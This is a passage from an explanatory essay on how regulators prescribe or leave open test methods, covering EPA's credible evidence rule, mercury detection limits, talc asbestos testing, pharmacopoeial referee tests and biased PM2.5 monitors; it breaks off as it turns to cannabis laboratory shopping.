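The D.C. Circuit dismissed the industry challenge in August 1998 as unripe, meaning too early to judge, because there were "too many imponderables". It was not yet clear whether each of the roughly 130 tests would remain the benchmark, and the court called EPA's promise that other evidence must be "related" to the test result "highly abstruse". The rule might tighten some limits and leave others unchanged. A company that EPA sued on such evidence could argue then that the limit had changed. A second challenge failed in 1999 for the same reason.

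The answers therefore came from individual cases. Howard, Guerrero and Ohta review these cases in *Test Methods Matter* (2010). All three are lawyers who defended a company against a prosecution that relied on the rule, and they write as critics of EPA, but the pattern they report does not consistently favour their side.

| Case | Evidence other than the reference test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Public Service Co. of Colorado, 1995 | Plant's own opacity monitor, showing over 19,000 violations in five years | Admitted, before the rule was final |
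| Hawaiian Cement, 1997 | Past violation notices, internal memos, computer modelling | Admitted |
| Exide, 1999 | Plant's sulphur dioxide monitor | Admitted |
| LTV Steel, 2000 | Coke works' continuous monitor | Admitted, and the Kaiser Steel defence failed |
| Public Service Co. of New Mexico, 2003 | Opacity monitor, which an environmental group called irrefutable | Relevant, but the company could still contest it with Method 9 results |
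| Georgia Power, 2004 | Opacity monitor, showing thousands of exceedances | Admitted, though an appeals court reversed the judgment on other grounds |
| BP Amoco, 2009 | Evidence outside the plant's permit, in a contract dispute between buyer and seller | Rejected |

Most of these cases involve the situation the rule was written for, in which a plant has a monitor that records violations but no stack test for the same days. Georgia Power defended itself by arguing that its own monitors were unreliable, but it had no Method 9 data to offer instead.

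*Sierra Club v. Tennessee Valley Authority*, decided by a federal appeals court in 2005, is less clear-cut. Method 9 readings at the Alabama power plant covered at most 0.5% of its operating time, and the court accepted the radar-gun analogy. But it refused to let the plaintiffs use monitor data from before May 1999, when Alabama adopted its own version of the rule, observing that EPA would have had no reason to insist that each state adopt the rule if it changed nothing. This contradicts Herman's memo and partly supports industry's argument, since a change that can't apply retroactively is more than a clarification. Other evidence could count for later dates, but the claims ultimately failed because of the authority's legal immunity.

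The prosecution of San Diego Gas & Electric, which Howard and colleagues worked on, tested the rule in a case where the method defined what was being measured. US rules on asbestos removal apply to material containing more than 1% asbestos, and the regulations define that percentage by a method that averages all the layers of a sample. In 1993 EPA published a new method that reports each layer separately, but never put it through rulemaking. If a pipe coating has 5% asbestos in a layer that makes up a tenth of its volume, and none elsewhere, the averaging method gives 0.5% and the rules don't apply, while the 1993 method gives 5% for that layer and they do.

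Prosecutors relied on the layer-by-layer approach and argued that the credible evidence rule let them. In 2006 the judge dismissed the main charges. The government obtained a new indictment and won guilty verdicts, but the judge ordered another trial. Of the government's eighteen samples, twelve were unrepresentative debris, two were incomplete and four had been tested in ways that didn't follow the official method. An appeals court upheld the order for a new trial in March 2009, saying that the rule, even if it applied, did not stop a judge from excluding evidence that was more prejudicial than informative. The judge later excluded the government's test results from the retrial, and by October the case was over.

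None of the decisions up to 2010 struck the rule down, but EPA may have amended it since. Anyone relying on it in 2026 should check the current regulations (the clause for new plants was section 60.11(g) of title 40).

### Which test a party must run, and what may count against it

In Kaiser Steel, the court concluded that because EPA's regulations told plants which test to run, only that test could prove a violation. The 1997 rule separated the choice of test from the proof of a violation. A plant still has to run the reference test, or an alternative that EPA has approved, and may not substitute a more lenient one. But a monitor reading, a memo or an engineer's testimony can show that the plant broke the limit on days when it did not run the test.

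Most of the case for a prescribed method still holds under this separation. Official results remain comparable, and a plant still can't choose the official test that favors it. Compliance is somewhat less predictable, because a manager can no longer assume that a passed stack test is enough to show that the plant complies. Whether the limit keeps its stringency depends on how closely the other evidence tracks the reference method. An opacity monitor and a trained observer both estimate how much light the smoke blocks, so their results are easy to relate. The two asbestos methods measure different things, so a result from one is a poor guide to the other unless the analyst also recorded the thickness of each layer, since the average can then be calculated.

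Asbestos also shows the problem with accepting two methods that disagree. Howard and colleagues report that at least ten states adopted the 1993 method, and that some states accept both methods as equivalent. In states that accept both, the same pipe coating can be regulated or unregulated depending on the test used, so a contractor who wants to avoid the removal rules can request the test that leaves the coating unregulated.

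Allowing other evidence also lets enforcers select the results that suit them. An enforcer who runs five independent tests on the compliant product at 96 and presents only the worst has a 58% chance of finding a failure, the same chance the maker of the product at 104 had of finding a pass. A plant can also select, since the rule lets it defend itself with other evidence. EPA limits this to some extent by requiring companies that certify compliance to consider material information that points the other way. The link to the reference test, the defendant's own evidence and a judge willing to exclude bad samples can limit selection by prosecutors and citizen groups.

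## The case for letting the tested party choose its method

Under EPA's 1997 rule on evidence, plants still ran the test that the agency had named. That October, the agency announced that it wanted to stop naming tests wherever it could. *Performance Based Measurement System* (1997) set out a plan in which EPA would state how good a measurement had to be, and a regulated party could use "any appropriate analytical test method" that met that standard. EPA expected cheaper monitoring and better data.

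### Why a regulator might stop naming methods

One reason to allow free choice of method was speed. A laboratory with a better method could ask EPA to approve it, but approval often took several years, and EPA called its own system a major barrier to new monitoring technology.

Mercury in water shows how slowly the list of approved methods could change. EPA approved two mercury methods in 1974. In November 1993 it convened a panel of trace-metal experts in Boston, most of them marine chemists with more than ten years' experience of measuring trace metals in seawater, and the panel recommended a far more sensitive technique. EPA's *Guidelines Establishing Test Procedures for the Analysis of Pollutants* (1998) describes a first draft in late 1994, trials in four laboratories in 1996, a larger trial in late 1997 and a formal proposal in May 1998. EPA approved the new method, Method 1631, in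 June 1999. Much of that time went on trials that any new method ought to pass, so free choice wouldn't have saved all of it. But for 25 years no method on the official list could measure lower concentrations of mercury than the 1974 ones.

Another reason is that no single method suits every sample. Method 1631 is so sensitive that mercury from the air can spoil a sample by seeping through the wall of an ordinary plastic bottle. *Mercury in Water Using CVAFS*, an entry in the National Environmental Methods Index, advises laboratories to dilute samples with more than 100 nanograms per litre (ng/L) of mercury before bringing them into the clean room. For a factory with dirty waste water and mercury in its air, an older, cruder method may give a more trustworthy result.

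Organic pollutants raise a similar problem. Gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a sample, can often detect smaller amounts on its own than when coupled to a mass spectrometer, but the mass spectrometer makes the identification more certain. A laboratory testing clean river water needs sensitivity, while one testing waste water full of similar compounds needs to be sure which chemical it has found, so a rule that names either method will be wrong for one of them. Laboratories made a related objection to California's single method for testing cannabis.

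### Criteria in place of a named method

If a regulator knows what it needs from a measurement, it can write that down and leave the procedure open. Codex Alimentarius' *Amendments to the Procedural Manual* explains how a committee that writes a food standard can do this. It must cover at least the following:

| Criterion | What the committee specifies |
|---|---|
| Applicability | The foods and the range of concentrations for which the method must work |
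| Precision | The spread of results within one laboratory and between laboratories, taken from a trial involving several of them |
| Recovery | The share of the substance present that the method extracts and measures |
| Selectivity | How far other substances may interfere |
| Detection and determination limits, where relevant | The smallest amount that a laboratory can tell from a blank, and the smallest that it can put a reliable figure on |
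| Linearity | Whether the reading rises in proportion to the amount |

Codex defines the detection limit as the reading from a blank sample plus three standard deviations of that reading, and the determination limit as the blank reading plus six or ten standard deviations. If blank readings average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 units, a laboratory can claim to detect 0.3 units but can quantify only amounts of at least 0.6 or 1.0 units, depending on the multiple used.

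A committee may also name a method it likes and ask the Codex methods committee to turn it into criteria. The methods committee looks at how the method performed in its validation trials and sets numbers from that. Once the committee has endorsed them, the numbers replace the named method in the food standard. To judge precision it compares the method with existing ones, and where there are none it can use the Horwitz equation, which predicts the spread between laboratories from the concentration alone:

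$$\text{spread between laboratories (\%)} = 2^{\,1-0.5\log_{10} C}$$

Here $C$ is the concentration as a fraction of the sample's mass. At 10 mg/kg, the threshold for sulphite labels, $C$ is 0.00001 and the predicted spread is about 11%. At 100 mg/kg it is 8%. The sulphite test strip that Bhujel and colleagues tried had a spread of 13.2% at 100 mg/kg within a single laboratory. Results usually vary more between laboratories, so the strip would probably fail. Their titration, with a spread of 3.9%, would pass easily.

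But titration also gave a result three times as high as LC-MS/MS on cauliflower. Selectivity criteria would catch this only if somebody validated the method on cauliflower or something similar. Otherwise, a regulated party can meet the criteria on easy samples and then use the method on a difficult one. Codex's applicability criterion is meant to prevent this, and it is probably the one regulators should enforce most strictly.

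EPA's plan was similar. Each programme would choose criteria, such as precision and accuracy, based on the decision the measurement had to support and how much uncertainty was acceptable for that decision. A company would have to show that its method met the criteria before relying on it, continue to show this afterwards, and keep the records and a written certification.

Like Codex, EPA excluded method-defined quantities. The exclusions covered particulate matter from chimneys, which cement makers had fought over in Portland Cement, and five-day biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of water pollution based on how much oxygen microbes use in a sample over five days.

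Unlike the 1997 notice, the proposed Method 1631 included specific numbers. Analysts could change how they prepared the sample and trapped the mercury if they passed two sets of tests, one on pure water with a known amount of mercury added and one on the kind of water they meant to analyse. If the change might affect sensitivity, they also had to show a detection limit no higher than 0.2 ng/L or, where the legal limit was above what the method could reliably quantify, no higher than a third of the legal limit. A plant with a legal limit of 12 ng/L could therefore use a variant with a detection limit as high as 4 ng/L.

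### How the EPA policy ended

EPA wanted every programme to start using the new system by September 1998. According to EPOnline's *Progress toward implementation* (2000), a trade-press account, the offices that regulate air, water and waste had strongly resisted a single scheme because Congress had given each a different law to enforce. The agency settled the dispute by agreeing on goals and letting each office decide how to meet them. In January 2006 NACWA, the association of public sewage utilities, carried a news report in which Ephraim King, a senior official in the Office of Water, said that most EPA offices, including his own, still prescribed a specific method, instrument or technique. Reviving the policy was only under discussion.

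In *Flexible Approaches to Environmental Measurement* (2009), EPA gave up on a single protocol for validating every measurement, including those made with techniques not yet invented, calling it "simply not possible". It still thought that criteria independent of any method might sometimes be possible. It promised to be more flexible, work with outsiders on validation and decide faster on proposed alternatives, but the notice created no enforceable rights.

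The same notice explains why free choice takes more work than it seems to. If a rule names a detailed procedure, a laboratory that follows it needs almost no further validation, because the procedure already contains its own quality checks. If a rule sets only a required accuracy, somebody has to validate each method that a laboratory wants to use, and an inspector has to understand the validation. EPA had asked in 1997 how much expertise state inspectors would need for this. So the policy failed because it was hard to administer, which isn't much evidence against performance criteria themselves.

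The idea survived within single methods, and laboratories defended it. Carmakers and other industry groups had challenged Method 1631 in court. As part of the settlement, EPA proposed in October 2001 to turn many of the method's recommendations for avoiding contamination into requirements. Under the proposal, a plant could ignore the new requirements "in its discretion and at its peril", but a state agency testing the same plant could not. Contamination can only add mercury to a sample, so the industry groups had reason to want strict rules for regulators' tests.

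EPA (2002) reported that nineteen commenters opposed the requirements and that only the industry groups that had sued supported all of them. The opponents said that a laboratory that could pass the quality checks should be free to choose how it did so, and that the proposal would lock users into current technology just as better equipment arrived. EPA agreed and kept most of the steps as recommendations. It also noted that some of the proposed requirements, such as working "as far as possible" from airborne contamination, would have been unenforceable.

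### Mercury that a test could not see

None of this helps much if the criteria omit the one that matters, as they did for mercury under the Clean Water Act by leaving out sensitivity. Anyone who discharges waste water into American rivers, lakes or coastal waters needs a permit, and must generally measure pollutants with a method from EPA's approved list. The list has several methods for many pollutants. When EPA added Method 1631, it kept the old mercury methods and said that if a permit named no method, the discharger could use any of them that met the permit's other requirements.

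*Analytical Methods for Mercury in National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES) Permits* (Hanlon, 2007), a memo from the head of EPA's wastewater office, compares the methods' quantitation levels, the smallest amounts a laboratory can reliably measure.

| Method | EPA approval | Quantitation level (ng/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 245.1 and 245.2 | 1974 | 200 |
| 245.7 | 2007 | 5 |
| 1631E | 2002 (first version 1999) | 0.5 |

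| Water-quality criterion | Mercury (ng/L) |
|---|---|
| Many states, human health | 50 |
| Many states, aquatic life | 12 |
| Great Lakes, human health | 1.8 |
| Great Lakes, wildlife | 1.3 |

Method 1631E can detect mercury down to 0.2 ng/L, though it can't quantify it at that level. As written, the old methods measure only down to four times the loosest of these criteria and more than 150 times the strictest. *Determination of Mercury in Water by Cold Vapor Atomic Absorption Spectrometry* (O'Dell, Potter and colleagues, 1994), the text of Method 245.1, allowed laboratories to extend the range by using a larger sample but didn't require them to.

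Suppose a factory's waste water contains 150 ng/L of mercury in a state with a criterion of 12 ng/L. Its laboratory runs Method 245.1 and reports "did not detect". The report is true and everyone has followed the rules, but, as Hanlon pointed out, it shows only that the level is below 200 ng/L. The official who reads the application must decide whether the discharge has a "reasonable potential" to push the river over the criterion. If the official treats "did not detect" as "none", the permit may contain no mercury limit. At 10 million litres a day, the factory would then release about half a kilogram of mercury a year without violating a mercury limit.

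The problem returns when a permit sets a limit. A factory with a limit of 12 that monitors by Method 245.1 could report full compliance every month while discharging at any level up to 200.

No one knows how many dischargers chose an insensitive method on purpose. Method 245.1 was familiar, and many may have kept using it for that reason. EPA said in 2014 that it had never expected applicants to choose an insensitive method, "thereby masking the presence of a pollutant", when a better one was on the list. It also admitted that it had no data to predict where or how often a more sensitive method would detect a pollutant that earlier tests had missed.

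### The 2014 rule on sensitive methods

Hanlon's memo told states what EPA expected but created no new legal duty, and some states doubted that they had the power to insist on a particular method. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System (NPDES)* (2014) settled the point with a rule for nearly all chemical pollutants. Where approved methods exist, an applicant for a permit must use one that is "sufficiently sensitive". A method qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions, all based on its minimum level, which is another name for the quantitation level:

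1. The minimum level is at or below the water-quality criterion for the pollutant.
2. The minimum level is above the criterion, but the discharge contains so much of the pollutant that the method can put a figure on it anyway.
3. No other approved method has a lower minimum level.

Hanlon's example of the second condition is a state with a criterion of 2 ng/L. Method 245.7 is good enough there if it measures 5 ng/L or more, but not if it detects nothing, because the true concentration could still be between 2 and 5 ng/L. Whether the method is acceptable therefore depends on the result, which makes sense because an insensitive method is a problem only when it finds nothing.

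The permitting authority, usually a state agency and sometimes an EPA regional office, makes the decision. EPA's *Sufficiently Sensitive Test Methods*, instructions for general permits in New England, describes the checks in order. The reviewer first checks whether the laboratory used an approved method. If it did and it measured the pollutant, the data pass. If it detected nothing, the reviewer compares the reporting limit with the criterion for that stretch of water, adjusted for any dilution the state allows. A limit at or below the criterion passes. A limit above it may make the application incomplete if some approved method could have reached the criterion. If none could, the laboratory must have used the most sensitive approved method available.

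A discharge permit application that relies on a test that isn't sensitive enough is "incomplete". The authority can demand new data and doesn't process the application until it has them. Because discharging without a permit is illegal, a new factory that picks an insensitive test delays its own opening.

For monitoring under an existing limit, the rule drops the second condition. The permit must specify a method that can measure down to the limit, or the most sensitive approved method if none can, even if the plant expects to be so far over the limit that a less sensitive test would detect the excess. Florida's environmental agency, DEP, goes further for mercury, requiring plants with a limit below 200 ng/L to use method 1631E.

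The rule still lets an applicant choose any approved method that is sensitive enough, including the cheapest or the one that gives the lowest reading on its own waste water. When commenters asked EPA to add accuracy and precision to the criteria, it replied that it had already considered both when it approved the methods. That is true on average over the waters EPA tried, but not necessarily for a company with an unusual waste stream. The rule therefore prevents only one of the three ways of getting a favourable result described earlier, which is using an insensitive method.

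Other openings are narrower:

- A laboratory may use a higher minimum level for a difficult sample, if it can show that it made a reasonable effort to clean the sample up first.
- Where no approved method exists, an applicant may use any suitable method and describe it. EPA had proposed to require sensitivity here too, but dropped the idea after comments.
- Factories that send their waste to a public sewage works instead of a river are outside the rule, though the sewage works can set its own requirements.
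- Dilution can rescue an old method. If a state lets a plant count on twentyfold dilution in a river with no mercury of its own, the criterion of 12 becomes 240 at the pipe, and Method 245.1 is sensitive enough.

Some commenters complained that better detection would force plants to install new treatment although nobody had changed their limits. EPA conceded that this could happen, denied that the rule made any limit stricter, and didn't estimate the cost. Its position is stronger here than in the dispute over the credible evidence rule. The criterion of 12 ng/L to protect aquatic life is based on mercury's effects on fish and other wildlife, so it doesn't depend on the test. Limits based on what good treatment equipment achieves do depend on the test, as in Portland Cement, and EPA made an exception for some of them. If a permit's limit is "no detect" and rests on equipment that may leave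 traces of mercury, the authority may accept the older method on which the limit was based.

### Asbestos in cosmetic talc

Mercury testing had an approved list of methods and an official who could send an application back, but cosmetic talc testing in the United States had neither. Talc can form in the same rock as asbestos, whose fibres cause cancer when inhaled. While the FDA was considering test requirements in the 1970s, the cosmetics trade association wrote its own method, J4-1. It adopted the method in 1976, and companies used it voluntarily.

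The method starts with X-ray diffraction, which identifies minerals by the pattern in which they scatter X-rays. The analyst looks for amphiboles, a family of minerals that includes several kinds of asbestos, and uses an optical microscope only if the X-rays show some. The X-ray step has a detection limit of about 0.5% by weight. The method doesn't look for chrysotile, the most widely used kind of asbestos.

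At J4-1's detection limit of 0.5%, a gram of powder would contain well over a billion asbestos fibres if each were 0.005 mm long and 0.0005 mm wide. A transmission electron microscope can detect and identify single fibres, and an analyst who examined a millionth of a gram of that powder would have more than a thousand to find. In 2019 an FDA contractor reported chrysotile in a bottle of Johnson & Johnson's baby powder at no more than 0.00002%, one 25,000th of J4-1's detection limit.

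Lawsuits against Johnson & Johnson have brought out documents about how it chose methods of testing talc for asbestos. A laboratory can detect smaller amounts of asbestos if it concentrates the sample first, for instance by spinning the powder in a heavy liquid so that the denser amphiboles sink and the talc floats. In a letter from the mid-1970s, a company employee explained that the company's proposed method deliberately left out a concentration step because including one would not serve its interests worldwide. This is very direct evidence of method shopping, though it concerns only one company. In 2018 the Reuters journalist Lisa Girion reported from such documents that some tests between 1971 and the early 2000s had found small amounts of asbestos in the company's talc or powder, and that the company hadn't told regulators. She also reported that most of the internal tests she saw had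 found none.

Johnson & Johnson denies that its powder contained asbestos, citing thousands of tests over decades by its own and independent laboratories. It says that its testing went beyond the industry method and included electron microscopy, that further tests on the 2019 bottle found nothing, and that plaintiffs' lawyers quote old documents out of context. Its lawyers also argue that opposing experts count ordinary splinters of amphibole as asbestos fibres. Telling the two apart is a real difficulty in microscopy and a legitimate reason to be wary of the most sensitive methods. The negative results from electron microscopy count for something, but those from X-ray diffraction are weak evidence, like a "did not detect" by Method 245.1, because the method can miss small amounts of asbestos.

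In 2022 Congress told the FDA to set standard methods for detecting asbestos in talc products. The agency's December 2024 proposal would have required manufacturers to test each batch of product, or the talc going into it, with both polarised light microscopy and transmission electron microscopy, unless they relied on a certificate from a qualified supplier. A product whose maker didn't comply would have counted as adulterated and been illegal to sell. The FDA withdrew the proposal in November 2025, saying that it needed to consider further the questions raised in comments and that it meant to propose a new rule. The withdrawal left the choice of asbestos test with the companies that sell the powder.

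## Free choice in routine testing, with an official method for disputes

The FDA also lets drug companies choose how they test their products. But if anyone disputes the quality of a batch, the result from one published method determines whether it meets the standard, whatever the company's own test found. Cosmetic talc has no such safeguard.

The official method comes from a pharmacopoeia, a book of legal standards for medicines. Each medicine or ingredient has an entry, called a monograph, which lists the tests it must pass, the limits, and the method for each test. A private non-profit organisation, also called USP, publishes the United States Pharmacopeia (USP). The EDQM, the medicines-quality directorate of the Council of Europe, publishes the European Pharmacopoeia.

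### How the official method gets the last word

In the United States, the rule starts with section 501(b) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A drug with a name that the pharmacopoeia recognises is adulterated, and so illegal to sell, if its strength differs from the pharmacopoeia's standard or its quality or purity falls below it. The same clause requires the pharmacopoeia's tests to be used to determine this. A company may still sell a drug that differs from the standard if the label plainly states the difference. If the FDA thinks an official test is inadequate, it can ask the pharmacopoeia for a better one and, if it doesn't get one, set a test by regulation.

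Section 6.30 of USP's General Notices, the rules that apply to all its monographs, lets companies use other methods. USP's *Testing Practices and Procedures*, the text of that section in the 35th edition, allowed an alternative that offered advantages such as better accuracy or easier automation, if the company validated it and showed that it gave "equivalent or better results". Only results from the official methods were "conclusive". USP's *Quality standards and regulatory predictability*, a set of answers to questions from a December 2025 webinar, gives nearly the same requirement for alternatives today, that they be "fully validated" and "equivalent or better".

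The FDA explained how it would enforce this in its 1980 compliance guide, *Performance of Tests for Compendial Requirements on Compendial Products*. Companies may use any scientifically sound alternative method to release batches, but in a dispute the pharmacopoeia's official method is the "referee test". A company has to use the official method for release only if it promised to, for instance in its application for approval, or if no other test is appropriate. That last condition would naturally cover method-defined quantities, such as how much of a tablet dissolves in a stirred vessel in half an hour.

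The European Pharmacopoeia likewise lets a company use another procedure if it allows an "unequivocal decision" on whether the product would have passed the official one. In case of doubt or dispute, EDQM explains, the official procedures are "alone authoritative".

Europe is stricter in that a company needs its regulator's agreement before using an alternative method. An article in the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Technology (March 2020) identified no other pharmacopoeia or regulator that required approval in advance. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because a company seeking American approval for a drug has to describe its test methods in the application anyway. EDQM also leaves a company's alternative method off the certificate it issues for an ingredient when the monograph's methods are suitable, so the certificate refers buyers to the official methods.

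### What "equivalent or better" asks for

Under USP's *Verification of Compendial Procedures*, a laboratory that uses the official method doesn't have to validate it again. It only has to document that the method works on its own product, under its own conditions.

A company that prefers an alternative method must fully validate it, showing that it is accurate, precise and specific (Codex uses "selective"), and then compare it with the official method. Since December 2023, European companies have had a European Pharmacopoeia chapter on how to make this comparison, announced in EDQM's *New general chapter on comparability of alternative analytical procedures* (2023). According to ECA Academy's *New Ph. Eur. Chapter Comparability of Alternative Analytical Procedures*, the chapter adds no new requirements.

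An ordinary significance test is a poor way to compare a new method with the official one, because less precise measurements make the new method easier to approve. Suppose a company wants a faster assay, which is the test of how much active drug a tablet contains, and runs both methods six times on the same batch. The official method averages 98% of the labelled amount and the new one 99%, and repeat results from each have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. The test finds no significant difference, because with so few runs a gap of 1 point could be chance. If the standard deviation were 3 points, a gap of 3 points would also count as chance.

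For an equivalence test, the company must first set the largest difference it will accept between the two methods, say 2 points, and then show that the 90% confidence interval for the true difference lies entirely within that limit. With six runs of each method, the interval is −0.05 to 2.05, so the new assay narrowly fails. With twelve runs of each and the same averages, the interval narrows to 0.3 to 1.7, and the assay passes. Under an ordinary significance test, the assay would be rejected on those twelve runs because the difference is statistically significant.

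No single margin is right for every product. Many tablets have to contain between 90% and 110% of the labelled amount. An assay that reads 2 points high leads to the same decision as the official method for a batch at 98%, but it turns a failure into a pass for a batch that has decayed to 89% near its expiry date. The European wording handles this better than the American because it covers the pass or fail decision as well as the number. The Pharmacopoeial Discussion Group, through which several pharmacopoeias align their texts, requires a harmonised procedure to yield both the same results and the same accept or reject decision, according to the definition quoted in USP's *Pharmacopeial Harmonization*. Even for harmonised procedures, the 35th edition of USP made its own method decisive in a dispute, so a batch could in principle pass in Europe and fail in the United States.

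A company's method can be more accurate than the official one and still not decide whether a batch complies. Suppose the official assay is an old titration that counts some of the drug's breakdown products as drug, and the company's newer method separates them. On an ageing batch the titration gives 91% and the newer method 88%. The newer result is closer to the truth, but the batch complies, because under USP's *Applicability of Standards* the official tests determine a medicine's strength and purity. If the pharmacopoeia chose its limit with the titration in mind, enforcing that limit with the newer method would make it stricter, the mismatch that worried the court in Portland Cement. The solution is to replace the official method, and USP asks companies to submit their alternatives for that purpose.

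### Why a lenient test is worth less

Suppose a company's own assay reads 1 point high. Under the referee rule, the company benefits from the extra point only as long as nobody runs the official method, whereas it would keep that benefit if its own assay were final. A regulator or a buyer can run the official method at any time, because USP standards apply from production until the expiry date.

A company that expects an official retest has to allow for its own method's errors. Suppose the limit is 90%, both methods have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the company wants no more than a 1% chance that a batch will fail the retest. If it has no other information about the batch, it should release only batches that measure 93.3% or above on its own unbiased assay. If its assay reads 1 point high, the cut-off becomes 94.3%. The company releases the same batches in both cases, so it gains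 nothing from using an assay that reads high. According to the FDA's guide, companies' own release limits are typically the same as the official ones or stricter, as one would expect if they take the official retest seriously.

This depends on somebody running the official method often enough. At a 5% retest rate, the penalty must be about 24 times the gain, by the earlier calculation. But USP lets testers decide how often to test, and the FDA's guide doesn't always require a manufacturer to test every batch for every item in the monograph if it has validated and controlled its process well enough. Regulators with their own sampling programmes, or customers who check what they buy, therefore have to do the retesting.

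A retest also provides limited evidence about a batch. The pharmacopoeia's limits apply to the sample tested, not to the batch (Pharmaceutical Technology, October 2020), so a few passing tablets are weak evidence about the rest. The official method can also miss contamination, as it did in the heparin case described in the section on optimising against a prescribed test.

### Air monitors that read 20% high

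Approved alternatives can also disagree with the reference method even when nobody chose a method for the result it would give. A well-documented recent case comes from US monitoring of fine particles (PM2.5), which are 2.5 micrometres across or smaller. State and local agencies do most of the measuring. If an area's air exceeds the limit, EPA designates the area "nonattainment", and factories there face tighter permits and controls.

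The reference method draws air through a filter for 24 hours and weighs the filter before and after. EPA also approves "equivalent" monitors, including the Teledyne T640 and its variant the T640X, which estimate the mass of particles from the light they scatter. These two were approved in July 2016, and the number of these monitors reporting data rose from about 30 in 2017 to about 400 in 2023 (EPA, 2024). Agencies liked the frequent readings and low maintenance, but noticed early on that the monitors read about 20% higher than filter samplers beside them, and higher still in smoke.

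One likely reason is that light-scattering monitors treat all particles as optically alike, while smoke and damp particles scatter light differently. EPA had judged the T640's equivalence in field trials, which can't cover every kind of air at 400 sites. Yet EPA's approval is generally the only assurance agencies have that a monitor will match the filter, according to *RFC 26002* (2026), a letter from the Association of Air Pollution Control Agencies (AAPCA).

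The bias became more important in 2024, when EPA cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). The Allegheny Front's *What a court ruling on upholding a Biden-era air quality standard means* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the new limit in June 2026. An area with 8 µg/m³ by the filter method meets the new limit, but a monitor that reads 20% high would put it at 9.6. The area would need air at 7.5 µg/m³ or cleaner to pass on that monitor.

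### A correction that left much of the bias

Teledyne wrote the correction itself, and EPA approved it in April 2023. EPA's *Update of PM2.5 Data From T640/T640X PM Mass Monitors* (May 2024) announced that the agency was applying the correction to all the earlier readings in its database, which went back to 2017. EPA first treated the equations as confidential business information, so state agencies had to comment on them without seeing them. Teledyne later agreed to release the equations, but EPA posted them only after the comment period had closed.

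At 20 °C or below, the formula multiplies readings up to 10 µg/m³ by about 0.813 and subtracts 1.861 from higher ones. Above 20 °C, it multiplies readings up to 5 µg/m³ by the same factor and subtracts 0.925 from higher ones. The table applies it to a monitor that reads 20% high at every level.

| Monitor reading (µg/m³) | Filter value | Corrected, 20 °C or below | Corrected, above 20 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
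| 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| 12 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 24 | 20.0 | 22.1 | 23.1 |

The correction works well at low concentrations but is too small at high ones, because it subtracts a fixed amount while the error grows with pollution. Real monitors' bias also varies with the weather. EPA (2024) defended the temperature rule in its replies to comments by saying that its data showed a larger bias in the cold. But Georgia EPD (2026), the state's environmental agency, found the same under-correction in real readings, especially above 10 µg/m³.

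Hanley (2023), in EPA notes for monitoring agencies, expected the update to bring the bias within the agency's goal of plus or minus 10% at almost all routine sites, apart from some with heavy wood smoke. Georgia EPD checked this with 68,096 pairs of readings from 217 sites across the country where both kinds of monitor ran side by side. NR3 Coalition's *Request for Correction under the Information Quality Act* (2026) reports that after the correction the T640 still read 6.4% high on average, more than 10% high at 68 sites (31%), and 57.6% high at the worst site. The coalition represents manufacturers who would pay for tighter controls, and Georgia has its own reasons to prefer low readings, but the data are paired measurements from many states and are consistent with EPA's claim that far more sites met the goal after the correction than before.

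Georgia EPD also tried a simpler correction, multiplying every reading by 0.813 regardless of temperature or concentration. Readings at only a few sites were then still more than 10% too high. When it recalculated EPA's corrected figures for its own monitors, it found differences of up to 1 µg/m³, which is large relative to the limit of 9 µg/m³. It blamed the differences on mistakes such as improper rounding and confusing "less than" with "less than or equal to".

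A setting on the monitor can matter even more than the formula. Teledyne's manual specifies a humidity control setting of 35% for the T640. From January to July 2025, Georgia EPD ran one monitor at 35% and another at 5% beside a filter sampler in Macon. Compared with the sampler, the first read 14.6% high and the second 15.0% low. If the filter value were 8 µg/m³, the two monitors would read 9.2 and 6.8, and most people looking at either result would never see the setting. Georgia EPD has since changed the setting in the Macon experiment to 20%, which looks better in preliminary results, and has set monitors at seven other sites to 10% or 20%.

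### Which filter reading to match

The disagreement also raised the question of what a correct reading is. EPA and the states audit monitoring sites with portable filter samplers, and the T640's bias looks smaller against these than against the agencies' own filter samplers. Georgia EPD argues that the monitors should match the agencies' own samplers, even if those read low. Most of the health studies behind the limit relied on such samplers, so if they read 10% low, EPA would have set the limit 10% low. Matching the more accurate audit samplers would then make the limit stricter in practice.

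EPA largely accepts the matching principle here. Teledyne fitted its correction to readings from filter samplers in routine use, and EPA's 2024 rule lets manufacturers base a national correction for an approved continuous monitor on the same kind of readings. The dispute is about how well the correction matches the monitor to those samplers.

The rules for air and medicines also differ in what happens when measurements disagree. A drug company with a bad result from its own assay can appeal to the official method. In Oregon, six T640 monitors read 20% to 70% higher than instruments beside them, yet the state had to accept the inflated figure for Klamath Falls, a town that had been trying to clean up its air. The T640's readings counted in their own right because EPA had declared them equivalent.

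Agencies can escape this, but it takes effort. EPA let them ask to keep the uncorrected data for a particular site and purpose if they could show that it met the accuracy goals better. This requirement made it harder for an agency to pick whichever version was lower. A county in Tennessee got two years of readings excluded from comparison with the limit. Georgia EPD has put filter samplers back beside almost all its T640s and made the filters the primary monitors, whose readings count, so the T640s can still supply quick readings for the public. AAPCA reports that other agencies are abandoning the T640.

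Those agencies are moving to a method that gives lower readings, which would look like method shopping if it weren't the reference method. Agencies that keep a continuous monitor can still choose between types that give different readings. In a study that the NR3 Coalition cites, which used data from before the correction, light-scattering monitors read 28% high on average, while monitors that measure how much the collected dust blocks beta radiation read 12% high.

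The coalition asked EPA in January 2026 to stop using T640 data in costly decisions until someone had independently tested the correction. EPA's page for the request, *RFC 26002* (2026), listed no reply in mid-March. By then EPA had missed its February deadline for deciding which areas fail the new limit. Reilly (2026), in *EPA to delay enforcement of life-saving air pollution rule*, suggested that the challenge to the monitors could be one ground for taking another year. In July a federal judge ordered EPA to make the decisions. The order would give EPA until early February, according to Lotshaw (2026) in *EPA Appeals Order To Determine Soot Standard Compliance*, but EPA is appealing it.

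## Whether a prescribed method ends laboratory shopping

Legal cannabis is a good test of how much a prescribed method can do, because dried flower sells for more when its label shows more THC, the main compound that makes people high. California, Washington and Nevada require a licensed laboratory to test flower before it reaches a shop, but the companies that grow or distribute it choose and pay the laboratory. On 1 January 2024 California imposed a single method for measuring THC in flower but still let companies choose their laboratory.

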